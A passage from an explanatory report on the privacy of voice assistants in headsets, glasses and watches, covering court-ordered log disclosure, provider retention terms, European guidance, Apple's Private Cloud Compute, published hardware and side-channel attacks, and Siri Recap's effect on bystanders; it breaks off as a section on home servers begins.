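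The two sides later negotiated an end to the order. On October 9, 2025, the court approved a change that ended the duty to preserve new data as of September 26, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. OpenAI still held some data from April to September 2025, though none from conversations in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It said only a small legal and security team could open this data.

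The court later ordered OpenAI to disclose data as well as preserve it. In January 2026 District Judge Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT logs. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards the court relied on: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order would govern how the plaintiffs used the logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March the court ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million output logs.

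The detectors that Kacprzak and colleagues tested missed many identifiers, so identifying details are hard to remove thoroughly from 20 million conversations. OpenAI may well have better tools, but a few missed names in every thousand chats would still leave many thousands of people identifiable. The protective order matters because it limits what the readers may do with any details the software missed.

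Police can seek recordings too. Officers investigating a 2015 death in Arkansas obtained a warrant for data from a suspect's Echo. Amazon resisted on free-speech grounds but handed over the recordings in 2017, after the suspect agreed. Meta warns Quest users that it may share stored data with law enforcement. If a user has turned off audio storage, Meta could hand over a transcript but not a recording.

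### Intruders and observers of encrypted traffic

An intruder might get at stored speech by stealing an employee's password, exploiting a flaw in a server or finding a database that somebody forgot to protect. In 2017 the security researcher Troy Hunt reported that the makers of CloudPets, internet-connected soft toys, had left a database open to anyone online. The database contained references to more than two million voice messages between children and their families. Large assistant providers have much better security than a toy company, but they hold far more speech and so are more attractive targets. An intruder could have tried to take over the account of any of the 30,000 employees who could open Alexa recordings. Encrypting stored files helps if someone steals a disk, but does little against an intruder who has taken over an account with permission to read the files.

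Traffic analysis requires no break-in, because encryption hides a message's content but usually leaves its size, timing and destination visible to the internet provider and to whoever runs the Wi-Fi. A burst of data from a headset to an assistant's servers probably means that someone has just spoken, and the size of the burst suggests for how long. A steady stream in the other direction may be music. Over several weeks, these patterns can reveal when somebody is at home and when they go to bed.

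Software trained on enough examples can sometimes guess the request itself from encrypted traffic. In *I Can Hear Your Alexa*, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) used such software to identify about a third of the commands spoken to an Echo, choosing among 100 known commands. Real users say far more than 100 different things, so an observer would do worse outside the laboratory.

Language models often send their answers a few words at a time, which gives someone observing the traffic a new clue. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained software to recognise from the sizes and timing of these pieces whether a written conversation with a chatbot concerned a chosen sensitive topic. It worked well on most of the 28 models they tested. This sort of attack gives the observer a probable topic but not the words. Providers can obscure the pattern by adding random padding or sending words in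 larger batches, though this uses more data or delays the answer. A VPN hides the traffic's destination from the internet provider, but the company running the VPN can then observe the traffic instead.

### What the providers' terms allow in late 2026

The table compares the written terms of the main assistants. Google's terms cover Gemini on phones and on Android XR, its system for headsets and glasses.

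| Assistant | Does the provider keep audio? | For how long? | Does it train on the speech? | Can the user refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ | Yes, unless the user chooses "Don't save" | Until the user deletes it, or for 3 or 18 months if the user sets a limit | Yes, on recordings and transcripts | Yes for audio, but transcripts stay for 30 days after the chat's last use |
| Gemini | Yes, if "Keep activity" is on | 18 months by default; 72 hours if "Keep activity" is off | On transcripts if "Keep activity" is on; on audio only if the user opts in | Yes, though people may still review chats for safety |
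| ChatGPT voice (2025 terms) | Yes, with the chat | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | On chats, depending on a setting; on audio only if the user shares it | Yes for training; deleting the chat removes the audio |
| Meta AI on glasses | Yes, by default | Up to a year | Yes, on recordings and transcripts | No, but the user can delete recordings afterwards |
| Meta AI on Quest headsets | Only if the user allows it | Up to a year if allowed; otherwise Meta deletes it after processing | On transcripts by default; on audio only if the user allows storage | Yes for audio; the user can delete transcripts afterwards |

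The ChatGPT row combines OpenAI's general retention terms with its 2025 help page on voice mode. Both are older than GPT-Live, so the details may have changed.

Meta's two rows differ even though both products send speech to the company's servers. Quest owners can still refuse to have their recordings stored, according to Meta (2025). Owners of the glasses could too until April 2025. PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (2025) reported that Meta withdrew the option shortly after Amazon stopped letting some Echo owners process requests on the device. The same spoken reminder could now leave a recording on Meta's servers for a year if made through the glasses, but for a few seconds if made through a Quest headset.

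With almost every provider, it is easier to refuse to have your audio kept than your transcripts. Apple, for example, introduced its "Improve Siri and Dictation" setting in 2019, after reports that contractors were listening to Siri recordings, and since then it has kept audio only from people who opt in. It said at the time that it would continue to use computer-generated transcripts from everyone. These defaults do little to protect someone who asks about a medical test, because the transcript still contains the request.

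Users who opt out of storage can also lose some functions. If an Alexa user chooses "Don't save", Amazon deletes their Voice ID, the stored voice profile that lets Alexa tell members of a household apart, according to Amazon's *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically*. Gemini users who turn off "Keep activity" lose access to some connected apps. If they send feedback about a bad answer, Google still collects up to 24 hours of their preceding chats with the feedback and may keep them for three years.

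After Amazon deletes a recording, it may keep using a system that it trained on that recording. It also keeps records of what Alexa did, such as the reminders Alexa set. In the clinic example, a user could delete both the recording and the transcript and still leave the reminder "ring the clinic about test results" in Amazon's cloud.

### What European regulators ask of providers

The EDPB's guidelines on voice assistants, adopted in 2021, set a stricter standard than most of these terms. They explain how Europe's privacy regulators interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the older rules on electronic privacy, but they are not law.

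According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a provider needs no separate consent to answer a request, since the user has asked for it. Training models on the recordings, identifying people by their voices and building advertising profiles are different purposes that generally do need consent, and the provider shouldn't treat a request for the weather as agreement to them.

The EDPB reasons that people can't have consented to a recording they didn't mean to start. A provider that discovers an accidental recording should therefore check whether it has another legal ground for keeping it and, if not, delete it. Meta's limit of 90 days after detection seems lenient by that standard.

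The guidelines give voice identification extra protection because the GDPR treats biometric data used to identify someone as especially sensitive. A provider needs explicit consent to identify people by voice, and the EDPB recommends creating, storing and matching voice profiles on the device rather than on a remote server. It also asks providers to filter out background voices where they can, and to inform guests and passers-by as well as the account holder. Informing passers-by is particularly difficult with glasses, whose wearer may pass hundreds of people in a day.

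Under its European terms, Google relies on consent to use audio for improving its services, but on "legitimate interests" to use chats for the same purpose. This GDPR ground lets a company use data without asking first if its reasons outweigh the effect on people's rights. The EDPB accepted in a 2024 opinion that it can sometimes justify training AI models, so Google's position is at least arguable. Campaigners dispute how far the ground extends. The Next Web reports that the privacy group noyb has filed complaints with 11 national regulators against Meta's use of it for AI training.

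## Can a cloud be built so that its operator cannot read the speech?

End-to-end encryption lets a messaging company deliver messages it can't read, but it doesn't work for an assistant, whose language model needs readable words. Confidential computing gets around this by decrypting the request only inside an isolated part of the server's hardware. The isolation should keep out even the people who run the server.

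Apple's version is Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which the company introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for its devices. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, uses it on phones, computers and the Vision Pro headset. PCC is unusually well documented, although Apple wrote most of the documentation.

### How the device checks the server

In the usual form of confidential computing, the processor encrypts a program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. This doesn't protect the speech if the program itself saves every request to a file. The user's device must therefore also check which program is running, which it does through remote attestation. When the server starts, its hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the software, called a measurement, which changes if anybody alters the software. The hardware signs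 the measurement with its own key, and the device checks the signature before it sends anything.

Suppose someone wearing a headset asks Siri to read a long email from a clinic and suggest questions for the doctor, and the job is too big for the headset. The steps below follow the account in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*:

1. Apple has already published the measurement of each software release in a public log. It can add entries to the log but can't remove one without leaving evidence.
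2. The headset asks for available servers. A routing computer offers a small selection, and each server supplies a certificate, a signed measurement and a public key.
3. The headset compares the measurements with the log. If it finds an inconsistency, it keeps the request and shows the user an alert, as Apple explains on a help page.
4. The headset encrypts the request and then encrypts the key to that request separately for each approved server. The computers that route the request can't read it.
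5. The request passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the headset's network address from Apple. A single-use credential shows that the request is valid without showing who sent it.
6. One server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. Whenever a server restarts, it also discards the key to its own storage, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

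Apple derived this design from five requirements.

| Requirement | What it demands | How Apple tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses the data only to answer the request and keeps none of it | Deletion after the answer; new storage keys at every restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, without relying on staff to follow a policy | Servers run only software that Apple has signed; routing computers lack the keys |
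| No privileged runtime access | Apple's engineers can't get round the protections, even to fix an outage | No remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose logs |
| Non-targetability | Nobody can attack one chosen user without attacking the system broadly | Anonymous routing; only a few servers can open each request |
| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can inspect the software and confirm that the live servers run it | Public log, published software and rewards for finding flaws |

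Apple's ban on privileged access, which means its engineers cannot log in to a live server to fix a problem, is perhaps the biggest departure from ordinary practice. Engineers at most cloud companies can do this, and may see users' data while they work.

Non-targetability is meant to prevent an attacker from choosing the victim. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access to a server might extract data while the server is processing it. As an invented example, suppose each device encrypts each request to 10 servers picked at random from 10,000. An attacker who controls one server could then open an average of one request in a thousand. Someone who makes 2,000 requests would have an 86% chance of having at least one exposed. The attacker couldn't know beforehand whose request it would be, but the text might identify the person, for example if it included a clinic's email to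 a named patient.

### What the user still has to trust

Attestation depends on the chip that signs the measurement. If somebody extracts the chip's signing key, or the manufacturer certifies a chip that it shouldn't, a fake server can pass the device's check. Apple designs the chip, writes the software and issues the certificates for its own hardware. To make tampering harder, it takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, fits a tamper switch, and checks the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. It has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls for setting up PCC, according to its certifications page.

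A valid measurement shows only that a server is running a particular release, and that release may have bugs. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the software that prepares PCC servers at start-up, which could undermine the system's privacy guarantees. Apple paid the researcher $150,000 for it. A server running the flawed release would have passed the device's check, since the release was genuine. The case is also an argument for Apple's openness, because the researcher found the flaw with a virtual copy of a PCC server that Apple provides for this purpose. No major provider of ordinary cloud assistants offers the public anything comparable.

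Outside inspection can also be delayed, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software. A device needs only the logged measurement, so it may send requests to software that no outsider has examined yet. The log would still preserve evidence of a malicious release, which should deter Apple from making one, but outsiders might not find that evidence until after the harm was done.

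When Apple announced the design, the security firm Trail of Bits called it far better than many existing designs (*PCC*, 2024). But it pointed out that Apple can keep its promise to retain no data only if PCC answers requests and never trains models on them. Apple says it doesn't train its foundation models, the large models behind its AI features, on users' private data or interactions.

According to its privacy notice of September 14, 2026, Apple receives the approximate size of each request and response, the features used and the time taken, none of it linked to the user's account. These details reveal little compared with a transcript.

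### What changed with the Siri of 2026

In September 2026, Apple released iOS 27 with a rebuilt Siri that can search a user's messages, emails and photos to answer a question. A single spoken request may therefore draw in far more personal data than the speaker says aloud. *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access in iOS* (Klosowski, 2026), a guide from the digital-rights group EFF, describes this deeper access as a trade-off for a more useful assistant. *How Much Of Your Personal Data* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the new Siri does as much as it can on the device and sends harder requests to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). It launched as a beta with a waiting list, for the iPhone 15 Pro and later models.

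Apple (2026) announced that it was withholding the new Siri from iPhones and iPads in the European Union but offering it there on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. It blamed EU competition rules, which it said would force it to give rival assistants direct access to users' private data.

Apple built the models with Google, using technology behind Google's Gemini models. This alone doesn't give Google access to requests, because a model sends nothing back to the company that helped develop it unless somebody connects it to that company's systems. A change in hardware affects privacy more directly. Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's chips in data centres that Apple controlled. Apple now also runs its most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud.

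Apple uses this model for complex reasoning and for "agentic" tasks, in which the assistant works with tools. The other cloud models, including the general-purpose AFM 3 Cloud, run on Apple's chips. The user doesn't choose the model. Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) quotes Apple's vice president of AI, Amar Subramanya, as saying the goal is to match each request to the model that gives the best response with the least delay. Asking Siri to compare several emails about test results and book an appointment might therefore involve Google's data centre, but Apple hasn't published a rule that would let users predict this.

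Google supplies the building and the servers, but Apple controls the PCC software. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes protections from several suppliers. Intel processors isolate the virtual machine that handles requests, Nvidia's chips protect the data while the model runs, and Google's Titan chip helps confirm that the server started correctly. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak users' data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's signing keys wouldn't be enough to impersonate a server.

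Google's engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the two companies built an open-source version of the software that runs the host machine, so that outsiders can inspect it. This matters because Google would normally control the host.

When Apple announced the expansion in June, it said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. It promised to publish all the software, give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, and update its security guide later in the year. The Google-hosted system therefore has a much shorter record of outside scrutiny than the original.

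### Which Siri requests go where

Apple's assurances about PCC don't cover everything said to Siri. *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, an Apple notice from February 2026, describes a weaker arrangement, in which a device sends audio to Apple's servers if it can't process the speech itself. Apple stores audio only from people who opt in, but it may keep everyone's transcripts for up to two years and have people review some of them. It files the transcripts under a random identifier that changes several times an hour, so they aren't attached to the user's account.

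That notice predates iOS 27, and the new Siri may handle transcripts differently. Apple's September notice on PCC covers only what happens to data inside PCC. Apple says its larger on-device model improves dictation and produces Siri's more expressive voices. This suggests that the newest devices can often keep the user's audio on the device and send PCC only text, though older devices may not be able to.

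The table combines Apple's notices from February to September 2026. The ChatGPT row is based on *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, and the voluntary sharing row is based on *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*.

| Route | When Siri uses it | Who can read the content, according to Apple |
|---|---|---|
| The device | Whenever its own models can do the job | Nobody outside the device |
| PCC on Apple's hardware | Requests that need a larger model | Nobody, including Apple |
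| PCC in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning and agentic tasks | Nobody, including Apple and Google |
| Apple's other Siri servers (notice of February 2026) | Speech that the device can't process itself | Apple, which may keep transcripts for up to two years |
| "Improve Siri and Dictation" | Only if the user opts in | Apple, whose employees may listen to stored audio |
| ChatGPT | When the user asks for it, or agrees when Siri suggests it | OpenAI |
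| Another company's app | When a request needs that app | The app's developer, under its own privacy policy |

Users can check some of this themselves. In the privacy settings of an iPhone, Mac or Vision Pro, they can turn on a report of requests sent to PCC or to outside services such as ChatGPT, then export it as a file. Probably few people will read the file, but those who do can see whether a particular question stayed on the device.

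### The Google Cloud notice

In July 2026 Apple began showing a notice before some features send data to Google Cloud. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*, reported that the notice appears in iOS 26 and iOS 27. It asks for permission, which the user can give once or for all future requests.

According to Cult of Mac's *Apple just added a Google Cloud warning for your iPhone’s AI features*, the notice appears with tools that generate images and shapes, in apps such as Pages and Freeform, and has nothing to do with Siri. Christoffel, by contrast, presents the notice as a consequence of PCC's move beyond Apple's own servers. The reports don't support the assumption that Siri shows the same notice whenever a spoken request goes to Google's data centre.

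Cult of Mac's account seems more likely to be right about Siri, partly because it says that Google can't keep the data from these image tools "for long", whereas PCC should keep nothing. But the article contrasts Google's servers with PCC too sharply. Part of PCC now runs on Google's servers, so the absence of a notice doesn't prove that a request stayed on Apple's hardware.

Apple's September privacy notice describes PCC without naming Google, and its help page about PCC alerts still refers to "Apple silicon servers". A person could read both and conclude that Google had no part in handling their requests. If the protections work, this mistake doesn't expose their data, but they can't weigh the risk of Google's involvement without knowing about it.

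### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have shown that someone who can physically reach a server can defeat the confidential-computing features of several widely used chips.

In *Battering RAM* (2025), De Meulemeester and colleagues placed a circuit board costing about $50 between a processor and its memory, and broke protections on Intel and AMD servers with an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of attack to current memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000 and control of the server's operating system. The researchers recovered secret signing keys from Intel's protected environment, which let them forge attestations, and showed that they could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's confidential AI chips. A user's device would have accepted the forged proof and sent its data to an unprotected machine.

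Intel and AMD replied that their technology isn't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That fairly describes what they had promised, but it weakens the case for confidential computing. The technology is meant to protect users from the cloud's operator, who has physical access to the servers.

Not every attack needs physical access. *StackWarp* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone who controls the host software could interfere with a protected virtual machine on AMD processors. AMD issued patches for this flaw, but the attacks on memory exploit a weakness in how the chips encrypt data in memory, and fixing that may require new hardware.

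None of these experiments attacked PCC. Apple's own chips have their memory in the same package as the processor, so a board made to fit under a removable memory module wouldn't work on them. The experiments are more relevant to the Google-hosted servers, which rely on the Intel and Nvidia technologies that *TEE.fail* examined. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone there, and the hardware ledger and the second vendor's attestation should make forgery harder. It is less clear that they would reveal a small device added to a genuine server. Apple's June announcement doesn't mention tamper switches or component imaging for Google's machines.

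A government might be able to exploit this gap. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes the systems architect Jonathan Sandhu, who asks what happens if Google has to comply with a government request that Apple would have fought. If PCC works as designed, Google has no readable speech to hand over. A government could still demand access to the machines, but it would have to compromise many of them to have much chance of catching one person's requests. It could also order Apple to weaken the software, but that would leave a trace in the public log. Either approach would be much harder than demanding stored transcripts from an ordinary provider.

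InfoQ goes too far when it describes the result as cryptographic proof that no operator can access the data. The cryptography proves only that a key signed a measurement. It doesn't prove that the key is still secret or that nobody has interfered with the server, because both depend on physical security where the hardware is made and where it runs.

### Google's Private AI Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing

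Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. 9to5Mac called it "pretty much its own implementation of Apple's solution". It runs Gemini models on Google's AI chips inside isolated hardware, and the phone verifies the system before sending data. One of the first features to use it was conversation summaries in the Recorder app on Pixel phones. Recorder turns speech into text on the phone, so the cloud only has to process the transcript.

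The security firm NCC Group reviewed Private AI Compute before its launch. The system uses a relay to hide users' network addresses, but NCC Group found that the timing of traffic through the relay could, in some conditions, help identify users. Google judged the risk low because many people use the system at once.

Private AI Compute doesn't cover everything that a Pixel owner says to Google. Google's terms for the Gemini assistant still allow humans to review chats, which would be impossible if no one at Google could read them. The same phone can therefore send one transcript to Private AI Compute and another to an ordinary cloud, and Google uses the Gemini name for both.

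Meta also introduced a system of this kind, Private Processing, in 2025, but it was for written tasks: summarising WhatsApp messages and suggesting replies. Apple's system is the most developed example for voice, since people routinely speak to Siri.

### How this affects the choice of location

PCC runs in the provider's cloud, as Alexa and ChatGPT do, but its privacy exposure is closer to that of on-device processing. Someone who trusts a Vision Pro to handle speech privately already relies on Apple's chips and operating system. Sending the request to PCC on Apple's hardware adds the risk of flaws in the server software and of tampering in the data centre. Sending it to PCC in Google's cloud also means relying on more suppliers and on a building that Apple doesn't control. These added risks are real, but small compared with the risk of giving a company a readable transcript that it can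 keep for years.

A home server that forwards transcripts to an ordinary LLM service can expose more than a sealed cloud such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which should prevent anyone from reading what it processes. A home server that also runs the language model doesn't need to forward transcripts, and its owner can unplug it or look through its logs.

Almost no headset owner could do the equivalent for PCC. The headset checks the signatures automatically, but the value of those checks depends on a few specialists reading the published software and on Apple continuing to publish it. That seems a good trade-off for someone worried about staff listening to recordings or about requests feeding an advertising profile. Someone who fears a government able to enter data centres has more reason to keep the request on the device.

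## What does processing inside the headset protect, and what still gets out?

If a headset handles the clinic reminder entirely on its own chips, from the wake word to the spoken confirmation, the provider has no recording for contractors to review, to train on, to lose in a break-in or to hand over under a court order. Someone monitoring the household's network traffic also sees no burst of data when the wearer speaks.

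These protections are stronger than a promise to delete, but the owner still relies on the manufacturer to keep the local option. Amazon removed that option from some Echo speakers in 2025.

Processing speech inside the headset doesn't remove every privacy concern, although Tom's Guide's *Siri AI may be privacy-first* claims that "there are no privacy concerns to be had" if data never leaves the device. Current headsets rarely keep a whole request on the device. Even when they do, the words can reach other people later, and the microphone may have picked up someone who never agreed to use the assistant.

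### Which voice functions run inside current headsets and glasses

Even a simple command such as "recenter my view" can leave a Meta Quest headset, because Meta lists it among the functions of Meta AI, which processes requests on Meta's servers. Dictation can stay on the headset. According to Meta's *Voice Dictation Privacy Notice* (2026), owners can turn on a mode that transcribes speech without an internet connection and stores none of it.

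Voice Control on Apple's Vision Pro lets people operate the headset and dictate text by speaking, and Apple says it works offline after a one-time download. Siri needs an internet connection, according to Apple's user guide. This doesn't establish whether audio leaves the headset, since Siri may transcribe speech locally and use the connection for something else. The older Vision Pro, with an M2 chip, can't run Apple's latest on-device model, according to MacStories' *visionOS 27*, so older and newer Vision Pros may differ in what they process on the headset.

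The US Department of Defense decides these settings for the wearer. One of its security rules, *Apple visionOS 26 must disable connections to Siri servers*, applies to dictation, which could contain sensitive defence information. Another, *Apple visionOS 26 must disable the use of voice assistant (Siri)*, has an exception only for accessibility.

On Android XR headsets, the assistant is Gemini, and the wearer can also share their view with it. Google's *Use Gemini Live on Android XR* warns that this shares the full view, including the room if the virtual environment is off, and advises wearers to ask other people's permission first.

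Meta's camera glasses send voice requests to the company. According to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*, owners in the European Union can still refuse to have the recordings stored, unlike owners in the United States. MacRumors (2025) reported that photos and videos stay on the paired phone unless the wearer uses them with Meta AI or turns on cloud processing.

| Device | Voice function | Where it runs | What the owner can check or change |
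|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Quest | Meta AI | Meta's servers | Turn Meta AI off, or refuse storage of audio |
| Meta Quest | Dictation | The headset, if the owner chooses | On-device setting |
| Vision Pro | Voice Control | The headset | Works offline after setup |
| Vision Pro | Siri | The headset and Apple's cloud | Siri settings show whether speech stays on the device |
| Vision Pro | Dictation | The headset or Apple's servers | Keyboard settings show which |
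| Android XR | Gemini | Google's cloud | Settings limit storage and training |
| Ray-Ban and Oakley Meta glasses | Meta AI | Meta's servers | Turn off "Hey Meta", or delete recordings afterwards |

If any of these functions still works with the internet connection cut, it doesn't need a server to process speech. Testing this on the glasses means turning off both Wi-Fi and mobile data on the paired phone, because the phone connects them to Meta's servers. The test can't rule out a later upload, because software can save a log and send it when the connection returns.

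### How words leave a device that processes speech locally

**Searches and tool calls.** Some answers, such as a weather forecast, have to come from the internet. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes a demonstration in which Siri fetched the World Cup schedule.

For some lookups, Apple uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets a device retrieve a database entry without revealing to the server which entry it requested. Apple's example is fetching a ready-made image that matches a common phrase. The method suits a database that one company controls, but hiding an open-ended web search is much harder.

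**Details about the request.** Even when the audio stays on the device, information about the request can be sent to the provider. Under its February 2026 notice on Siri, Apple may store the category of a request, whether it succeeded and the device's approximate location. To help Siri understand the user, the device may also send contacts' names, family relationships and the names of reminder lists. A list name such as "Chemotherapy" can reveal a lot about the user, even without a recording. As with transcripts, Apple doesn't attach this information to the user's account.

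**Crash and usage reports.** Google collects interaction logs, performance measurements, and crash and debugging information from Gemini. Apple's optional analytics can include trends in the content that its AI features process, though Apple uses techniques meant to avoid collecting any individual's content. Such reports normally reveal far less than a transcript, but a crash report from a carelessly written app could include the text the app was handling.

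According to Meta, developers run the voice features in their own Quest apps and set the privacy terms. A game with permission to use the microphone can therefore send a player's speech to its developer, even if the player has turned Meta AI off. On Apple devices, an app can request permission to use Apple's speech recognition, which may send the audio to Apple. Users can withdraw that permission in the privacy settings, separately from the settings for Siri and dictation.

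Siri conversations on the Vision Pro sync to the owner's other devices, so a question asked in the headset could appear on an iPad the family shares. Encrypting the synced copy keeps it from Apple but not from someone using the unlocked iPad. If backups include the assistant's history and the backup company has the key, a court can demand the history from that company even though the assistant's provider never received it.

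A device that answers personal questions locally has to store personal information, which a thief or malware could then reach. Apple keeps the index that Siri searches entirely on the device, which protects it from a break-in at Apple but makes the device more valuable to an intruder. Encryption and a screen lock should stop an ordinary thief, but they do less against malware that runs while the owner is logged in. An attack on one headset exposes only one household, not the millions that an attack on a provider can expose, though households usually lack the security team that a provider has.

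Someone who borrows a headset may be able to open the owner's conversations. The Vision Pro's guest mode lets the owner limit which apps are available, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Overview of Vision Pro's Privacy and Security Features* (2024). Police may also seize the headset and look for a conversation history stored on it. The owner would at least know about the seizure, but may not know when police ask a provider for data.

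### Speech in the motion sensors

A headset can capture speech even when its microphone is protected. Its motion sensors track the wearer's head so that the virtual scene moves correctly when they look around. Because the headset rests firmly against the face, these sensors also pick up some of the facial muscle movement and skull vibration caused by talking.

In Face-Mic (2021), Shi and colleagues used four commercial virtual-reality headsets and 45 participants to test whether software could get information about speech from these movements alone. According to the summary in *Beyond the Voice* (2025), the software identified speakers and their gender with high accuracy and had some success in reconstructing what they said. These results don't show that any app can turn head movements into a reliable transcript of a conversation.

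Earphones have a similar weakness. *A Survey of Earable Technology* (2025) describes two systems that inferred speech from earphones' motion sensors, one of them from only 200 readings a second. Limiting how often an app can read the sensors may therefore reduce the leak without stopping it. According to the survey, apps often need no explicit permission to read motion sensors, so someone who has denied an app access to the microphone may still have left this route open.

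Running speech recognition on the headset doesn't prevent this leak, because the leak bypasses the speech recogniser. The manufacturer would have to restrict access to the sensor data. Apple does this for some of the Vision Pro's other sensors. According to its *Eyes, Hands & Privacy*, apps never receive the wearer's eye movements and must ask permission before they can follow the structure and movements of the hands. Head movement is harder to withhold, since many virtual-reality apps need it to draw the scene.

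### Siri Recap and the people around the wearer

In September 2026 Apple announced two features for its newest watches. Both turn nearby speech into text. Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of speech when the wearer presses the watch's crown twice. Siri Recap, which was still in beta in early December, listens for conversations throughout the day and summarises them. The wearer has to turn Siri Recap on and can limit it to certain times and places, such as "only at work".

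Apple published a privacy paper with the announcement. According to passages from the paper in 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch’s new Audio Intelligence features work*, a small AI model on the watch first detects whether anyone is speaking, without transcribing anything. If somebody is, the sound enters the Secure Exclave, a part of the chip that neither apps nor the operating system can read. The watch encrypts the sound and passes it to the Secure Exclave of the wearer's iPhone. Software there transcribes the speech and condenses the transcript to less than half its length. The phone sends the condensed text and some context to Private Cloud Compute, which writes the summary.

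The table follows the account given by Apple.

| Data | Where it is | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Secure Exclaves of the watch and iPhone | Deleted once processed |
| Full transcript | Secure Exclave of the iPhone | Deleted once processed |
| Condensed transcript, with some context | Private Cloud Compute | Deleted once the summary is ready |
| Siri Recap summary | The wearer's devices, synced with end-to-end encryption | Up to 7 days with automatic deletion, or longer if the wearer saves it |
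| Live Rewind text | The watch | About 30 seconds after the display dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it |

Fortuna (2026) writes in *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* that the context can include calendar entries and a rough location such as "home" or "grocery store". Fortuna, who extracts evidence from Apple devices professionally, expects that neither a court nor a thief would find any audio if the design works as described. They could still find the summaries. Reyes (2026) points out in *New "Siri Recap" Feature for Apple Watches Can Create Summaries* that a week of summaries could reveal a lot to someone who breaks into the phone.

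This protects the wearer well, and it probably helped Apple justify a product that listens all day. Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026) presents the lack of stored audio as Apple's main point of difference from rival gadgets. Tsai's *Audio Intelligence* (2026) collects reactions, including a defence by the Apple commentator John Gruber, who thinks such devices are inevitable and would rather Apple set a careful example before others sell watches that record everything. Local processing makes all-day listening easier to defend for a company that advertises its privacy, but it isn't a precondition, since other companies already sell wearable recorders that keep full transcripts.

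Siri Recap involves much more listening than an ordinary assistant. If someone makes 20 five-second requests a day, a cloud assistant receives less than two minutes of audio, apart from accidental activations. With Siri Recap on for an eight-hour working day, the watch could process nearly 300 times as much, and much of it would be other people talking.

In *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, Cox (2026) tested the watch's feature for summarising nearby speech in a café. The watch summarised a chat with the barista, who did not know it was listening. While Cox sat in a corner typing, it also summarised the barista's conversations with other customers, including their holiday plans and the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lived. Cox hadn't consciously heard some of these details.

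Apple says that Siri Recap favours the conversation most audible to the wearer and doesn't label who said what, though names mentioned in the conversation may appear. *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a reviewer at The Verge who found that Siri struggles to tell when the wearer is in a conversation, because it doesn't learn the wearer's voice. This protects the wearer's privacy, since a stored voice profile would be another piece of sensitive data, but it may have made the café problem worse. With a profile, Siri might be able to leave out some strangers' conversations.

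Deleting the recording and full transcript also leaves no way to check a summary except by asking the people who were there. In IT Brief's *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026), a reporter found that a summary of a private talk with her husband got an important health detail wrong. A bystander may not even know that there is a summary to dispute.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* that Live Rewind sounds a chime when the wearer uses it, but Siri Recap gives people nearby no cue. The IT Brief reporter found it harder to ask for consent than with an ordinary recorder, because the feature is difficult to explain. The absence of a recording may not settle whether the feature is legal. A post in Privacy Forum's *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio "collection" feature looks problematic* argues that state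 laws requiring everyone's consent, such as California's, usually cover eavesdropping as well as recording. Some other states require the consent of only one participant, but in Cox's café case the wearer wasn't a participant. It is also unclear how much privacy the law grants people talking in a café.

Apple could one day move the last step from its cloud to the phone, keeping the whole conversation on the wearer's own devices. This would remove the remaining risk from Apple's servers, but the barista's words would still end up in a customer's summary. Where speech is processed limits who receives it, but not how much a device captures or what software infers from it. The barista would gain more from a light on the watch, or from a customer who turned the feature off before ordering.

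## What changes when speech goes to a server the user runs?

A headset or speaker that is too weak to run a good language model can send the request to a more powerful computer in the same house. The request then doesn't have to go to an assistant company, but whoever set up the computer becomes responsible for protecting what people say. The voice system in Home Assistant, the open-source home-control software, can work this way.

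### From the microphone to the home server and back

The household needs a computer that is always on and at least one satellite, a small device with a microphone and usually a speaker. In a fully local setup, a request goes through five steps:

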